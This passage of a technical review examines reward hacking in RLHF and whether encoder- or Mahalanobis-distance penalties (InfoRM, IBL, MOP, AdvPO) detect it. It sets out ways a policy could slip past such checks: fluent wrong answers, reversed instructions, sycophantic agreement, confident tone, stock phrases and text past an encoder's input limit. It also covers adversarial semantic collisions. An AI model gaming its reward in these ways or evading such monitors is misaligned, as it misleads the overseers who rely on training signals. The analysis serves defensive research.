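| Mistral-7B | 31.5% to 19.4% | 42.0% to 20.3% | 50.7% to 15.9% | 33.3% to 27.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.5% to 28.1% | 34.8% to 19.6% | 51.2% to 17.0% | 31.6% to 27.5% |

Adding IBL helped most on harmless prompts, where InfoRM alone still showed some hacking late in training. IBL's lead over InfoRM alone was 15 to 26 percentage points on these prompts and 3 to 12 on helpful prompts. Its lead over the KL penalty was only 4 to 6 points on harmless prompts, but 34 to 46 on helpful ones. The two penalties thus did about equally well where hacking was common, but IBL let the policy improve more elsewhere. The researchers tried KL weights from 0.0001 to 1 and chose the best, so a badly set weight is unlikely to explain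 the difference.

The gain also shrank when hacking was less of a risk. In a separate experiment with two helpful prompts for every harmless one, IBL won 28.5% of comparisons with InfoRM alone on harmless prompts and lost 19.8%. On helpful prompts, the result was nearly even, with 26.3% wins and 24.0% losses.

These win rates are better evidence than the hacking labels because GPT-4 compared overall quality instead of checking for three faults. But they still depend on GPT-4's judgement, so if GPT-4 and the reward model both overrate a style, a policy that adopts it will appear to improve.

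### Counting outliers during training

The researchers also propose a statistic for monitoring a training run, the Mahalanobis Outlier Probability (MOP). If the reference vectors have k features and follow a normal distribution, their squared distances D² follow a chi-squared distribution with k degrees of freedom. Its mean is k and its standard deviation is √(2k). For each new response, the test calculates

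p = P(χ²ₖ ≥ D²),

the probability that an ordinary response would lie at least as far away. The response counts as an outlier if p is below a chosen level, such as 0.01, and MOP is the proportion of outliers among the policy's responses. With 128 features, D² averages 128 and the 1% threshold is about 168.

The 1% figure is approximate. To bring the reference vectors closer to a normal distribution, the researchers keep only those inside a high-probability region. This reduces the estimated variance, so more than 1% of ordinary responses may exceed the threshold. They also apply a mapping that preserves local differences, to make hacked responses stand out more. MOP is therefore not a simple count of large values of the distance that IBL penalizes.

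MOP stayed low early in training and rose sharply when outliers appeared. The researchers used it to decide when to stop training on an ordinary reward model with Llama2-7B. The resulting policy had a higher win rate than one trained with a KL penalty on both datasets they tested. The distance is under much less optimization pressure as a stopping criterion than as a penalty, because the policy receives no reward for lowering it.

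Policies trained with IBL also had a low MOP, but this is weak evidence that they had stopped hacking. IBL directly rewards them for shorter distances in the same space, so we would expect a low MOP whether they had abandoned their exploits or moved to exploits near the reference set.

### The choice of features and distance

*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* compares distance measures in a way that bears directly on the use of a frozen encoder. With Llama2-7B and AlpacaFarm prompts, Mahalanobis distance clearly separated hacked responses from both the starting model's responses and the trained policy's normal ones. With Euclidean distance the groups overlapped heavily, and with cosine distance they all had a sharp peak near zero. Hacked responses apparently differed from ordinary ones in directions in which ordinary responses vary little.

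The comparison covers one model and one dataset, and Euclidean distance is sometimes useful. In 2024, Miao and colleagues used it to build a warning index. They grouped a policy's responses into clusters and measured the distance from each cluster's centre to the nearest response by the starting model. The index rose abruptly when outliers appeared. A cluster of similar hacked responses may be easier to detect than any single response in it.

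The other comparison was with the feature space of an ordinary reward model, where responses were more scattered and outliers did not reliably indicate hacking. The researchers conclude that IBL and MOP are suitable only for InfoRM's bottleneck space. Their evidence is a pair of two-dimensional t-SNE plots. t-SNE preserves which points are neighbours but can distort larger distances. The plots support the claim that the two spaces differ, but they do not measure how much worse the ordinary one is.

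Both results are discouraging for a general-purpose encoder. Such an encoder represents topic and meaning, so most of the variation in its vectors probably has little to do with preference. If such variation obscured hacking in the ordinary reward model, it is likely to do the same in an encoder, and good answers on rare subjects could be among the encoder's most distant points. The results also weaken one argument for a separate encoder, that training on preferences removes the features that mark a text as odd. InfoRM discards more information than an ordinary reward model and still produced clearer outliers.

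This is not proof, because the researchers did not test a sentence encoder. A sentence encoder could retain signs of repetition or drift that an ordinary reward model had lost. The choice of distance would still matter. A developer who chose cosine distance because it is standard for sentence vectors might miss exploits that Mahalanobis distance would reveal.

### Uncertainty in the reward head

An earlier paper, *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (Zhang, Ton and colleagues, 2024), gives a theoretical reason to measure distance inside the reward model. The model's features come mostly from pretraining on large amounts of text and tend to generalize well, but the weights w of its reward head are learned only from the preference data. The weights are therefore poorly determined in directions where those data vary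 little.

Let h be the last-layer features of a response, and let the matrix M be the sum of hhᵀ over all responses in the preference data, plus a small multiple of the identity matrix. Suppose that the ideal weights w* lie within a distance ρ of the fitted ones, as measured by M:

√((w* − w)ᵀ M (w* − w)) ≤ ρ.

Then the error in the reward that comes from the weights is at most

U = ρ·√(hᵀ M⁻¹ h).

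Suppose there are two features, and M has 100 and 4 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. One unit of the first feature, which is well covered, contributes an uncertainty of 0.1ρ, and one unit of the second contributes 0.5ρ. The theorem behind the formula assumes an infinitely wide network and allows a further constant error, so for real models U is more useful for comparing responses than as a literal bound.

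In tests that used a 13-billion-parameter gold model in place of human judgement, U rose as the scores of a 7-billion-parameter reward model diverged from the gold model's scores. On a summarization task, U tracked this divergence better than disagreement among three smaller reward models did.

The obvious use of U is to subtract it from each response's reward. Zhang and colleagues instead developed AdvPO, which trains the policy against the least favourable weights in the permitted region. Let δ be the average feature vector of the policy's responses minus that of a set of reference responses. The least favourable weights have an exact formula, and substituting them gives the objective

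w·δ − ρ·√(δᵀ M⁻¹ δ) − β·KL(π ‖ π₀).

AdvPO's penalty applies to the average response. If half the responses lie 2 units to one side of the reference average and half lie 2 units to the other, a penalty on individual distances would apply to all of them, but δ is zero, so AdvPO's penalty is zero. With a linear reward head, the policy can't use this to raise the average learned reward, because that reward depends only on the average features, which still match the reference average.

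AdvPO performed better than PPO, the standard reinforcement learning algorithm in these experiments. GPT-4 judged each pair of responses in both orders, and three people decided the cases where its judgments conflicted or it declared a tie. On 200 prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, AdvPO won 31% of comparisons and lost 20%. On 100 Reddit posts from the TL;DR summarization dataset, it won 75% and lost 18%. Against a policy trained with U subtracted from each response's reward, AdvPO won 36% and lost 24.5% on the Anthropic data, and won 67% and lost 30% on the summaries.

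AdvPO's lead on summaries is partly due to good reference responses. When PPO used the same references, AdvPO won 55% of the comparisons and lost 39%. Model selection may also have favoured AdvPO. Zhang and colleagues chose the PPO model with the highest validation reward, which risks picking an overoptimized one. For AdvPO, they also required that uncertainty had not kept rising.

The 2025 extension of InfoRM justifies IBL with similar reasoning. It derives a penalty of the same form as IBL from the lowest reward that any permitted set of weights would give a response. The derivation assumes a linear reward head, but InfoRM's head is a small neural network. The derivation therefore supports the design but doesn't prove that the actual penalty limits the reward model's errors.

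### Why an extreme reward requires distance

A linear reward head also limits how typical a high-scoring response can look. Let μ and Σ be the mean and covariance of the reference set's features. For a reward r = w·h + b, the reference responses have a mean reward r̄ = w·μ + b with standard deviation σᵣ = √(wᵀΣw). For any response,

r − r̄ = w·(h − μ) = (Σ^½ w)·(Σ^−½ (h − μ)).

The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality states that the dot product of two vectors is never larger than the product of their lengths. The lengths here are σᵣ and the Mahalanobis distance D, so

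|r − r̄| ≤ σᵣ·D, or D ≥ |r − r̄| / σᵣ.

A response whose reward is 5 standard deviations above the mean must therefore have a Mahalanobis distance of at least 5. The distance is exactly 5 only if the response's features have moved from their mean in the direction Σw, which raises the reward most for a given distance.

The inequality sets the same minimum distance from the reference set for an excellent answer and an exploit if both have a reward 5 standard deviations above the mean. It limits how much learned reward a policy can gain near the reference set, but not what share of that gain is false.

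The form of the penalty matters. With a linear head and an unsquared distance, the penalized reward r − λD is at most r̄ + (σᵣ − λ)·D. If λ is greater than σᵣ, the best possible response is exactly at the mean, because the penalty outweighs any gain in reward. If λ is smaller than σᵣ, moving further along Σw always raises the penalized reward. A squared distance avoids this abrupt change. The penalized reward r − λD² exceeds r̄ by at most σᵣ²/(4λ), which it reaches at D = σᵣ/(2λ).

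### How dimension weakens the bound

In a space with many features, ordinary responses are much farther than 5 from the mean, because each feature adds a small random deviation. With 4,096 features, the width of Llama2-7B's last layer, the squared distances of normally distributed responses average 4,096, with a standard deviation of about 90. Shifting the reward by 5 standard deviations in the most efficient direction adds 25 to the average squared distance, little more than a quarter of the squared distance's standard deviation. With 128 features, that standard deviation is 16, so the same increase of 25 is about one and a half standard deviations.

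The table applies this to a test that flags 1% of ordinary responses. The last column gives the highest reward a response can get without being flagged, which requires its features to be at their mean in every other direction of the feature space.

| Features | Average D² | Standard deviation of D² | Threshold for D² | Share flagged after a 5-standard-deviation reward shift | Highest unflagged reward, in standard deviations above the mean |
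|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 128 | 16 | 168 | about 21% | 13 |
| 256 | 256 | 23 | 312 | about 11% | 18 |
| 4,096 | 4,096 | 91 | 4,309 | about 2% | 66 |

With 4,096 features, the test would flag only about one in 50 shifted responses, compared with one in 100 ordinary responses. A policy could also offset the shift by making its responses slightly more uniform. It would need to reduce the squared deviations in other directions by only 0.6% to bring the average squared distance back to its ordinary level, compared with about 20% if there were 128 features. The same effect made responses look more typical than the reference set in the two-feature model.

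InfoRM is at the favourable end of this range. The 2025 experiments used 128 or 256 bottleneck features. In 2024, Miao and colleagues compared 32, 64 and 128 features, and 128 gave the best win rate on Anthropic-Harmless.

Even in 128 dimensions, an unsquared penalty increases little for a moderate shift. A shift of 5 standard deviations raises the typical distance from √128, or 11.3, to √153, or 12.4. If the reward had a standard deviation of 1 and a linear head, a shift of this size could raise the reward by 5, and IBL with λ = 0.1, the weight the researchers recommend, would subtract about 0.1. With 4,096 features it would subtract about 0.02. A penalty this weak can still eliminate conspicuous exploits at very large distances, which are the kind GPT-4 labelled.

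Averaging over many responses can reveal a trend across a training run that is too small to detect in single responses. In a batch of 64 responses with 4,096 features, the average squared distance has a standard deviation of about 11, so an increase of 25 would usually be noticeable. This may help explain why Zhang and colleagues' uncertainty measure rose along with the reward model's errors, even though individual outliers in an ordinary reward model's space were poor evidence of hacking.

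### What changes with a separate encoder

InfoRM's nonlinear head weakens the bound further. A neural network can be much steeper in some places than in others, so a short move in the bottleneck space may raise the reward by many standard deviations. Some limit remains, because an ordinary network of this kind has a maximum slope, and two responses with the same bottleneck vector still receive the same reward.

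A separate encoder does not provide even this limit, because the reward depends on the reward model's features h while the distance depends on the encoder's vector z. If a change of wording alters h but leaves z almost the same, the reward can rise by any amount that h allows while the penalty barely changes. The Cauchy-Schwarz argument does not apply here because it requires the reward and the distance to be functions of the same vector.

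A partial bound remains if the encoder's vectors can predict the reward. Suppose a linear regression on z explains half the variance of the reward in the reference set. The predicted part and the error term then each have a standard deviation of 0.71σᵣ. By the same inequality, the predicted part cannot become extreme unless the encoder distance grows. But a response could raise the error term by 5 of its standard deviations, adding 3.5σᵣ to the reward, without changing z.

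Developers could run this regression before training, using only the reference responses and their rewards. A large unexplained share would suggest that the penalty leaves much of the reward unprotected. A small share would be less informative, because the regression is fitted to ordinary responses and training may produce others for which the relationship fails.

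## Different texts that a sentence encoder treats as alike

An exploit looks normal to the encoder only if the bad response's vector is close to those of ordinary responses. Many bad responses meet this condition. Researchers have constructed some by searching for them, and everyday errors, such as a reversed instruction or a wrong number, can also leave a vector almost unchanged.

### Semantic collisions

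*Adversarial Semantic Collisions* (Song, Rush and Shmatikov, 2020) looked for "semantic collisions", texts that a model judges to be similar to a given text even though they are unrelated to it. These are the reverse of the usual adversarial example, in which a tiny change to the input produces a very different output.

The search requires full access to the model. It first treats each word of the collision as an adjustable mixture of the whole vocabulary, so that gradients show which changes would raise the similarity score. It then selects real words one at a time, and repeats both steps until the score stops rising. The "aggressive" form optimises only this score and produces incoherent text. For a line of chat about training to be a vet, it produced a garbled advertisement for a Canadian pharmacy. In the "natural" form, a language model generates the text, and the search favours probable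 words that also raise the score.

Song and colleagues attacked models for four tasks, all built on the pretrained networks BERT or RoBERTa.

| Task | What counts as success | Aggressive | Natural |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase identification, news sentences | The model accepts the collision as a paraphrase | 97.8% | 98.6% |
| Paraphrase identification, Quora questions | The model accepts the collision as a paraphrase | 97.3% | 88.8% |
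| Document retrieval | Adding the collision lifts an irrelevant article from around 900th place or lower into the top 10 | 49.9% | 12.3% |
| Response suggestion | The collision ranks first among the possible replies | 99.8% | 86.0% |
| Extractive summarization | The collision ranks first as the summary sentence | 99.4% | 30.4% |

The response-suggestion result is the most relevant because that model encodes the two texts separately and then compares their vectors, while the other models in the table process the texts jointly at some stage. However, the response-suggestion model still differs from a typical distance penalty because it uses the dot product, which can rise just because one vector gets longer. *GASLITEing the Retrieval* (2024), a later paper on manipulating embedding-based search engines, warns that relying on dot-product models may have biased earlier tests.

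Song and colleagues also tried to filter out collisions by their perplexity under a language model. A threshold that removed 90% of the aggressive collisions removed at most 5.2% of the real text on any task. For natural collisions, removing 90% of them also removed 94.9% of the real news sentences and 93.8% of the real chat replies, so the filter was useless against them. A KL penalty should likewise work much better against word salad than against fluent collisions.

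Newer encoders have collisions too. In *Query Obfuscation with Embedding-Optimized Noise (EON)*, Gupta, Adami and Dolson (2026) tested BGE-base, Jina v5 Nano and Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, the encoder used in *Trust The Typical*. They found unreadable strings of symbols whose average cosine similarity to ordinary queries was between 0.72 and 0.93, depending on the encoder and the benchmark. On the intent benchmark CLINC150, these strings retrieved the same top result as the real query 83% to 90% of the time. Larger versions of Qwen3-Embedding had the same weakness.

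Collisions are usually specific to one encoder. Gupta and colleagues' collisions transferred poorly between encoders, and none of the news-sentence collisions that Song and colleagues found with BERT worked on RoBERTa. A simple gibberish classifier also rejected every string that Gupta and colleagues tested.

A typical-looking exploit is in one respect easier to produce than a collision, because its embedding can fall anywhere in the region that thousands of reference responses cover, while a collision has to match one particular text. But the exploit must also earn a high reward from the reward model, and training must be able to find it without the encoder's gradients. Exploits are therefore more likely to come from errors that language models already make than from strings of symbols.

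### Small edits that change the meaning

Some software uses cosine similarity to check whether a rewritten instruction still means the same thing. *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (Frias, 2026) audited one such check, which used a shortened vector from the encoder nomic-embed-text-v1.5 and flagged rewrites whose similarity to the original fell below 0.60. The check missed all 56 edits that broke the meaning, none of which scored below 0.83. One edit changed "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug" in an instruction about participants with chest tightness, and the two versions had a similarity of 0.9608.

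The check did worse on changed quantities and on obligations weakened from "must" to "should" than it did on negation. In one of the two test sets, every weakened instruction was closer to its original than any faithful rewrite was to its own.

Frias attributes this mainly to wording. Reversing an instruction may take one word, while a faithful paraphrase can replace nearly all of them. When Frias compared reversals and paraphrases that shared the same number of words with the original, the two best of nine encoder configurations distinguished them with an AUROC of 0.79 to 0.90. The vectors contain some information about the reversal, but differences in wording usually outweigh it. Each condition had only 10 pairs. *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* (2025) offers some support, since a text-only sentence encoder separated plain captions from negated ones along a distinct direction.

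Larger benchmarks give similar results. *Sentence Smith* (Li, Michail and colleagues, 2025) tested 29 encoders on a sentence, a paraphrase of it, and an altered version with a different meaning. The encoders placed the altered version at least as close to the original as the paraphrase in 31% of cases when a word had been replaced by its opposite, 29% when the sentence had been negated, and 21% when two roles had been swapped, as in "the tiger bites the snake" for "the snake bites the tiger". *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) reports that general-purpose encoders average 58.64% accuracy on SemAntoNeg, a multiple-choice test of negation and antonyms on which guessing would give 33.33%.

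Michail, Psychias and colleagues (2026) tested in *ALEE* whether a translation was closer to the original English sentence or to an altered one. Negation was the easiest change to detect, while swapped roles, antonyms and more general terms were harder. The difference from *Sentence Smith* fits Frias's explanation, because neither English sentence gains much of an advantage from sharing words with the translation.

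Longer texts made the task harder. In one of the *ALEE* datasets, accuracy was on average 15.4% lower for paragraphs than for single sentences, although the alteration affected only one sentence in either case. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) reports a similarity of 0.98 between the encoder SONAR's vectors for a long sentence about research grants and a negated near-copy. Responses in RLHF are often several paragraphs long, so a single false claim probably moves their vectors even less than these sentence-level results suggest.

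Encoders are particularly poor with numbers. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (Deng, Duan et al., 2025) introduced EmbedNum-1K, a set of 1,000 financial questions, each with two answers that differ only in a number. For the question "Who owns over 15% of the company?", an encoder should place "Investor Alice owns a 20% stake" closer to the question than the same sentence with 5%. Thirteen encoders chose correctly 54% of the time on average across all number formats, while guessing would score 50%. On the original version, which used whole numbers up to 999, Qwen3-Embedding-8B scored 53.7% and OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small scored 52.7%. Qwen3-Embedding-8B did better with some formats, reaching 69.9% on percentages written with a % sign.

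Despite these scores, changing a number can still move the vector, but the direction may have little to do with the number's size. *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways* (2026) found that similarity between numbers followed their spelling more closely than their value in 19 of 24 encoders. By that pattern, 1,900 may be closer to 1,906 than to 2,000, but it may also be closer to 19,000 than to 2,000.

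### A correct answer and a fluent wrong one

Suppose a user asks what GROUP BY does in SQL, a language for querying databases. A correct answer explains that it gathers rows with the same value in a column, so the query can compute a total or average for each group. A wrong answer says that it divides the query among several machines working in parallel. Both answers name the clause, describe a mechanism and say when to use it.

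*A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucination in LLMs* (Marín, 2026), the source of this example, covers 212 questions in nine domains, including programming, finance and medicine. For each question, a non-expert wrote a wrong answer from memory, and a language model wrote another. The average similarity between the correct answers and the person's wrong ones ranged from 0.72 to 0.92 across four encoders. The model's wrong answers were closer to the correct ones, averaging 0.86 to 0.96. The same person wrote all the human answers, so other people's wrong answers might be more or less similar to the correct ones.

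The effect on a penalty follows from geometry. If two vectors have length 1 and cosine similarity c, the straight-line distance between them is

√(2 − 2c).

The encoder gte-small gave the model's wrong answers an average similarity of 0.955 to the correct ones, which corresponds to a distance of 0.30. By the triangle inequality, a wrong answer at that distance can be at most 0.30 farther from its nearest reference response than the correct answer is from its own. With λ = 0.5, the penalty can therefore lower the wrong answer's score by at most 0.15 more than the correct answer's. If the reward model scores the wrong answer one point higher, it stays at least 0.85 ahead after the penalty. Reversing the order would require λ to exceed 3.3, even if the wrong answer had moved directly away from the reference set.

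Mahalanobis distance does not have this limit, because it gives heavy weight to small movements in directions where ordinary responses hardly vary. But the ordinary responses in the reference set include affirmative and negative sentences, large and small numbers, and instructions to take a drug and to avoid it, so either version of a sentence can look typical. Even if an encoder distinguished "withhold" from "administer" perfectly, both might still get the same outlier score.

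How well embeddings help detect hallucinations, or false statements by language models, depends on the type of error. In Sinha (2025), *The Semantic Illusion*, a detector that combined embedding similarity with two other scores caught 95.8% of answers swapped in from other questions, with no false alarms. On ChatGPT's subtler errors in the HaluEval benchmark, a threshold on scores from OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large that caught 94.9% of wrong answers also flagged every correct one. When GPT-4o-mini judged the same kind of answers, it caught only 67% of the errors but wrongly flagged just 7% of correct answers. The text therefore contained the information needed to find many of the errors.

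Encoders did better in other studies. Marín reports an AUROC of 0.941 for cosine similarity on HaluEval, far above Sinha's result. Marín compared answers with the question, while Sinha compared them with a source document, which may explain part of the gap. Ricco, Cima and Di Pietro (2025, *Hallucination Detection*) used embedding distances to identify hallucinated answers with 66% accuracy. But on TruthfulQA, where false answers reflect common misconceptions, Marín found that they tended to be closer to the question than true answers. If the reference set were close to the questions in the same way, a distance penalty would favour the misconceptions.

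### Endings that hardly count

A passage's position in a text also affects how much it changes the vector. Lee, Goel and Ramchandran (2024), in *Quantifying Positional Biases in Text Embedding Models*, added placeholder Latin to essays, reviews and other documents. The table shows the average similarity to the original when the added text made up 20% of the total, for three groups of encoders that differ in how they represent word positions.

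| Method of representing position | Filler at the start | Filler at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute position embeddings | 0.885 | 0.963 |
| Rotary embeddings (RoPE) | 0.819 | 0.968 |
| Linear attention biases (ALiBi) | 0.981 | 0.999 |

The early part of a text counted more even when the researchers shuffled the sentences, so people's tendency to put important points first does not fully explain the effect. The researchers suspect that the encoders learned to rely on the beginning because long training texts were cut off at the end.

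Encoders also have a maximum input length, and if the software cuts off the excess, that text has no effect on the vector. *Algorithm Selection with Zero Domain Knowledge via Text Embeddings* (2026) lists limits of 2,048 tokens for an older Gemini encoder, 8,192 for its successor and about 32,000 for Qwen3-Embedding-8B. With the older Gemini encoder, a policy could write 2,048 ordinary tokens and then any text that the reward model scores highly, without increasing the distance. Developers can prevent this by choosing an encoder whose limit exceeds the longest response they allow, or by encoding long responses in pieces.

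### Gibberish and repetition

Early overoptimization often produces gibberish or heavy repetition, which an encoder should detect more easily than a subtle error. Some evidence supports this. In the comparison by Uppaal and colleagues described earlier, the frozen encoder rejected every outlier that came from a very different kind of text. Gupta and colleagues found that random strings almost never retrieved the same result as a real query, and that shuffling one of their optimized strings sharply reduced its similarity to the query. Accidental nonsense is therefore unlikely to match a particular ordinary text, but these retrieval tests did not measure how far the nonsense was from a whole reference set.

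Sinha's success with swapped answers has a similar caveat. Each swapped answer was an ordinary answer to another question. A penalty could flag it as off topic if the reference set contained only answers to the current prompt, but probably not if the set pooled answers to many prompts.

Repetition does not always prevent a high similarity score either. Song and colleagues made one type of collision in which part of the text consisted only of very common words, often in long runs of "to". These collisions still ranked first in response suggestion 92.9% of the time. The search that produced them targeted that model, so the result does not show that accidental repetition looks normal.

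The filler experiment is closer to what happens in RLHF. A response that is all nonsense would probably be an outlier, but a good answer that ends with a little nonsense might not be. The hacked reply about cactus soil in the InfoRM work had this form. Its irrelevant ending was about a related subject, so the ending would probably have moved a sentence encoder's vector even less than Latin filler would.

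### Comparison with what reward models overrate

A change that the encoder misses matters only if the reward model also overrates it. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) describes biases towards long responses, lists and other formatting, and agreement with the user. *BiasReducer* (2026) also covers a preference for assertive language, even when the confidence does not reflect correctness. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) studies a bias related to the number of paragraphs.

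These biases vary between reward models. *One Bias After Another* (2026) compared correct maths answers of different lengths and found that an older reward model scored verbose ones higher, while some newer models scored them lower.

The table pairs each bias with the most relevant encoder measurement. The last column is inference because the measurements come from other kinds of text. They also mostly compare pairs of texts, rather than measuring distance from a reference set.

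| Feature the reward model may overrate | Closest encoder measurement | Would the outlier score rise? |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Filler making up 20% of a text left similarity at 0.96 or more when it came at the end (Lee and colleagues) | Probably little for padding that stays on topic, and not at all beyond the input limit |
| Confident tone | Changing "must" to "should" moved vectors less than faithful rewriting did (Frias) | Probably little |
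| Agreement with the user | Negated sentences were as close as paraphrases, or closer, in 29% of cases (Li and colleagues) | Probably little in a long answer; perhaps more in a short one |
| Lists, headings and paragraph breaks | None directly comparable | Probably little if the reference set includes formatted answers |
| Fluent factual errors | Right and wrong answers had average similarities of 0.72 to 0.96 (Marín) | Usually little, but more if the error brings in vocabulary from another subject |

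Confident tone and agreement with the user are the most worrying differences because they can make an answer worse while keeping its topic and most of its wording, and both are common in ordinary responses. Encoder vectors carry some information about tone. A classifier trained on the vectors of TruthfulQA answers reached an AUROC of 0.731, which Marín attributes to the true answers being longer and more cautious. A distance penalty would use that information only if the reference answers were consistently cautious.

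Correcting for length can lead to the same two features, sycophancy and expressed confidence. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that correcting a reward model for one bias redirects optimization towards others, and that a length correction is most likely to interact with these two. An encoder penalty that suppressed rambling or repetitive answers could have a similar effect, leaving the policy to gain reward by sounding certain and agreeing with the user.

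## Training a language model to reach chosen points in an encoder's space

Song and colleagues searched for semantic collisions using the gradients of the models they attacked. In reinforcement learning, the policy doesn't get those gradients, only a score for each finished response. Several recent experiments show how well a language model can learn from scores alone to control where its text falls in a frozen encoder's space. These experiments reward text for being close to a chosen point, whereas an encoder-distance penalty lowers the reward for text that is far from ordinary responses.

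### How Output-Space Search works

*Output-Space Search*, a January 2026 paper by Tobias Materzok, trains a small language model to write stories or short programs at requested coordinates. A fixed projection reduces the frozen encoder's vector for each text, E(x), from several hundred numbers to three:

z(x) = Uᵀ(E(x) − μ).

μ is the average vector of a collection of texts, and the columns of U are three directions. Materzok chose these mainly by principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a collection varies most. For stories, the first direction instead points towards the kind of story that the language model Qwen3 writes by default. An earlier paper, *Embedding-Aligned Language Models* (2024), also steered generation by a score defined over an embedding space.

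Each training prompt contains a writing task, a target z\*, and three example texts with their coordinates. Two of the examples lie near the target and one lies near its opposite, −z\*. The model, Qwen3-1.7B, writes a new text and estimates that text's coordinates. Its reward is

R = V·(3 + 3A + 1.5H).

V is 1 for a valid text and 0 for an invalid one. A program is valid if it runs and returns a 16-by-16 grid of cells, and a story has to be coherent. The value of A rises as the text gets closer to the target, and H rises as the model's estimate gets closer to the true coordinates.

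The training algorithm is a form of group-based reinforcement learning. For each prompt, the model writes seven texts, and the algorithm raises the probability of those that score above the group's average and lowers the probability of the rest. If one program is 0.1 from the target and the others are 0.3 away, the update favours the closer one, but the score contains no information about which lines of code made it closer.

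Materzok also blocked several shortcuts. A program that nearly duplicates one of the examples scores zero. Very short texts and texts that mention the coordinate system earn little or nothing for accuracy.

### How much control the model learned

Materzok tested the trained models on 7,000 requests each for code and stories. All three coordinates landed within 0.05 of the target for 66.7% of programs but only 6.6% of stories. On each axis taken alone, 33% to 47% of stories came that close. Three sample stories from the low, middle and high parts of the first axis had coordinates of 0.21, 0.36 and 0.52, and the median error on that axis was 0.071. The story model could therefore reach a region of the space but rarely a precise point.

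Accuracy improved during training, with the best checkpoints landing closer to their targets than checkpoints from the first 5% of the run, which had the same kind of prompt. Stories were less accurate than code, but they provide the cleaner comparison because their examples came from a fixed library. The code library grew as the model wrote valid programs, so later prompts could include examples closer to the target.

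The stories also stayed readable. GPT-5.1 rated their degeneration at 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.06 to 0.07 for stories the untrained model wrote with ordinary sampling. Stories written for different targets also differed in a separate encoder that was not used in training. In that encoder, stories written for the same prompt at different targets had an average similarity of 0.48, compared with 0.84 or more for the baselines' stories.

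The examples in the prompt were essential. Materzok took the trained code model and changed only its prompts, with these results on 1,000 new targets:

| Prompt | Programs within 0.05 of the target on all three axes, one attempt |
|---|---|
| Target and examples | 66.4% |
| Examples only, with the numerical target hidden | 65.8% |
| Examples shuffled, without labels for near and opposite | 31.5% |
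| Examples from the wrong part of the space | 0.3% |
| Target only | 0.0% |

The code model evidently learned to write programs that the encoder places near the examples, and it made almost no use of the numbers. Without examples, it produced no valid program in five attempts at each of nearly two thirds of the requests.

This weakens the case that the model had learned the layout of the encoder's space. But the test removed the examples only after training, so it does not show that a model trained without them would have failed. In Materzok's setup, the target changes with every request, so the prompt has to convey where it is, and the examples help do this. A distance penalty does not create that need, because the reference region stays fixed throughout RLHF and the policy can learn from thousands of scores which habits keep its outputs there.

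A model with 1.7 billion parameters learned from scores alone to control where its text fell in a fixed encoder's space, which is the main result that applies to the encoder-distance penalty. However, the model controlled only three coordinates, and the text could move freely in every other direction. A penalty computed from the full vector could register some of that movement.

The experiment also had no learned reward to exploit. Materzok did search for targets that produced high-scoring programs, and raised the best score from 0.371 in the original library to 0.395. That score played no part in training and came from an exact calculation of how patterns of cells evolve. The search therefore combined control of position with a separate objective, but could not show whether a policy would find text that a reward model overrates.

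### When similarity is the reward

Other researchers have used similarity in a frozen encoder's space as a training reward for ordinary tasks. The clearest failure is in *GRAPE* (Zhang, Zhuo and colleagues, 2025), which trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct to rewrite Chinese image-search queries for CLIP, a frozen model that places images and captions in a shared space. In one run, the reward was the cosine similarity between the rewritten query and the image the user wanted.

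Similarity rose steadily during training, while the share of queries that ranked the right image first fell sharply. The policy had learned to add phrases such as "real-world environment" and "atmosphere and mood", which fit almost any photograph. Zhang and colleagues explain this by splitting an image's vector into the average μ of all the images and a remainder z̃ that is particular to that image. For a query vector q, the similarity is then

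q·(μ + z̃) = q·μ + q·z̃.

Generic words raise q·μ, which is the same for every image. Suppose a rewrite raises q·μ by 0.05 and lowers q·z̃ for the right image by 0.02. The reward rises by 0.03, but the right image's score falls by 0.02 relative to any image whose q·z̃ has not changed. When the researchers rewarded the right image's rank instead, μ cancelled out of the comparison and retrieval improved. With the smallest CLIP model, the right image ranked first 53.3% of the time on a Chinese captions dataset, up from 49.8% with an untrained rewriter.

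A distance penalty cannot use the same remedy, because it is meant to reward closeness to the average. If μ is the centre of the reference set and q has length 1, any phrase that raises q·μ lowers a penalty based on cosine distance. In a chatbot, stock phrases that suit every answer could have this effect. The GRAPE result is only an analogy, since its μ is an average of images and its reward contained no model of human preferences. But it shows that reinforcement learning can find an easy way to raise similarity without gradients from the encoder, while the text gets worse at its task.

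In *RLNVR*, a less formal experiment, Krishnan and Evans (2025) used past posts from the platform Bluesky as something closer to a reference set. They trained a model with 0.5 billion parameters to write social media posts about news articles. They compared each new post with the past posts and multiplied each similarity by a measure of the past post's success. The reward was the largest product minus penalties for faults such as copying the prompt.

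After about 100 training steps, all eight posts in each batch were identical and consisted of little more than the article's headline and a link. Krishnan and Evans call this a form of reward hacking, but the collapse does not seem to have raised the reward. The eight sample rewards they give from early training average 0.36, as do the eight from when the posts began to converge, but the range narrowed from 0.21–0.48 to 0.35–0.38. The policy seems to have settled on a post that reliably earned a moderate score. When the researchers penalized similarity between posts, the policy began to repeat phrases within each post.

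Reports of degenerate text do not always mean that the encoder was fooled. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Rewards Enables Low-Resource Language Expansion without Alignment Tax*, trained Qwen3-4B on Tibetan–Chinese translation. The reward combined a frozen bilingual encoder's measure of similarity to a reference translation with a check that the output was in the right script. Average similarity rose from 0.559 to 0.716. BLEU, which measures word overlap with the reference, also rose, from 0.395 to 0.452, so the gain was probably not just an artefact of the encoder.

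The researchers added the script check because they expected a bilingual encoder to reward text that mixed the two languages. In the run without the check, which also rewarded BLEU, the policy did often mix them, but the similarity ended at only 0.231. The mixed output was therefore a training failure rather than a successful exploit.

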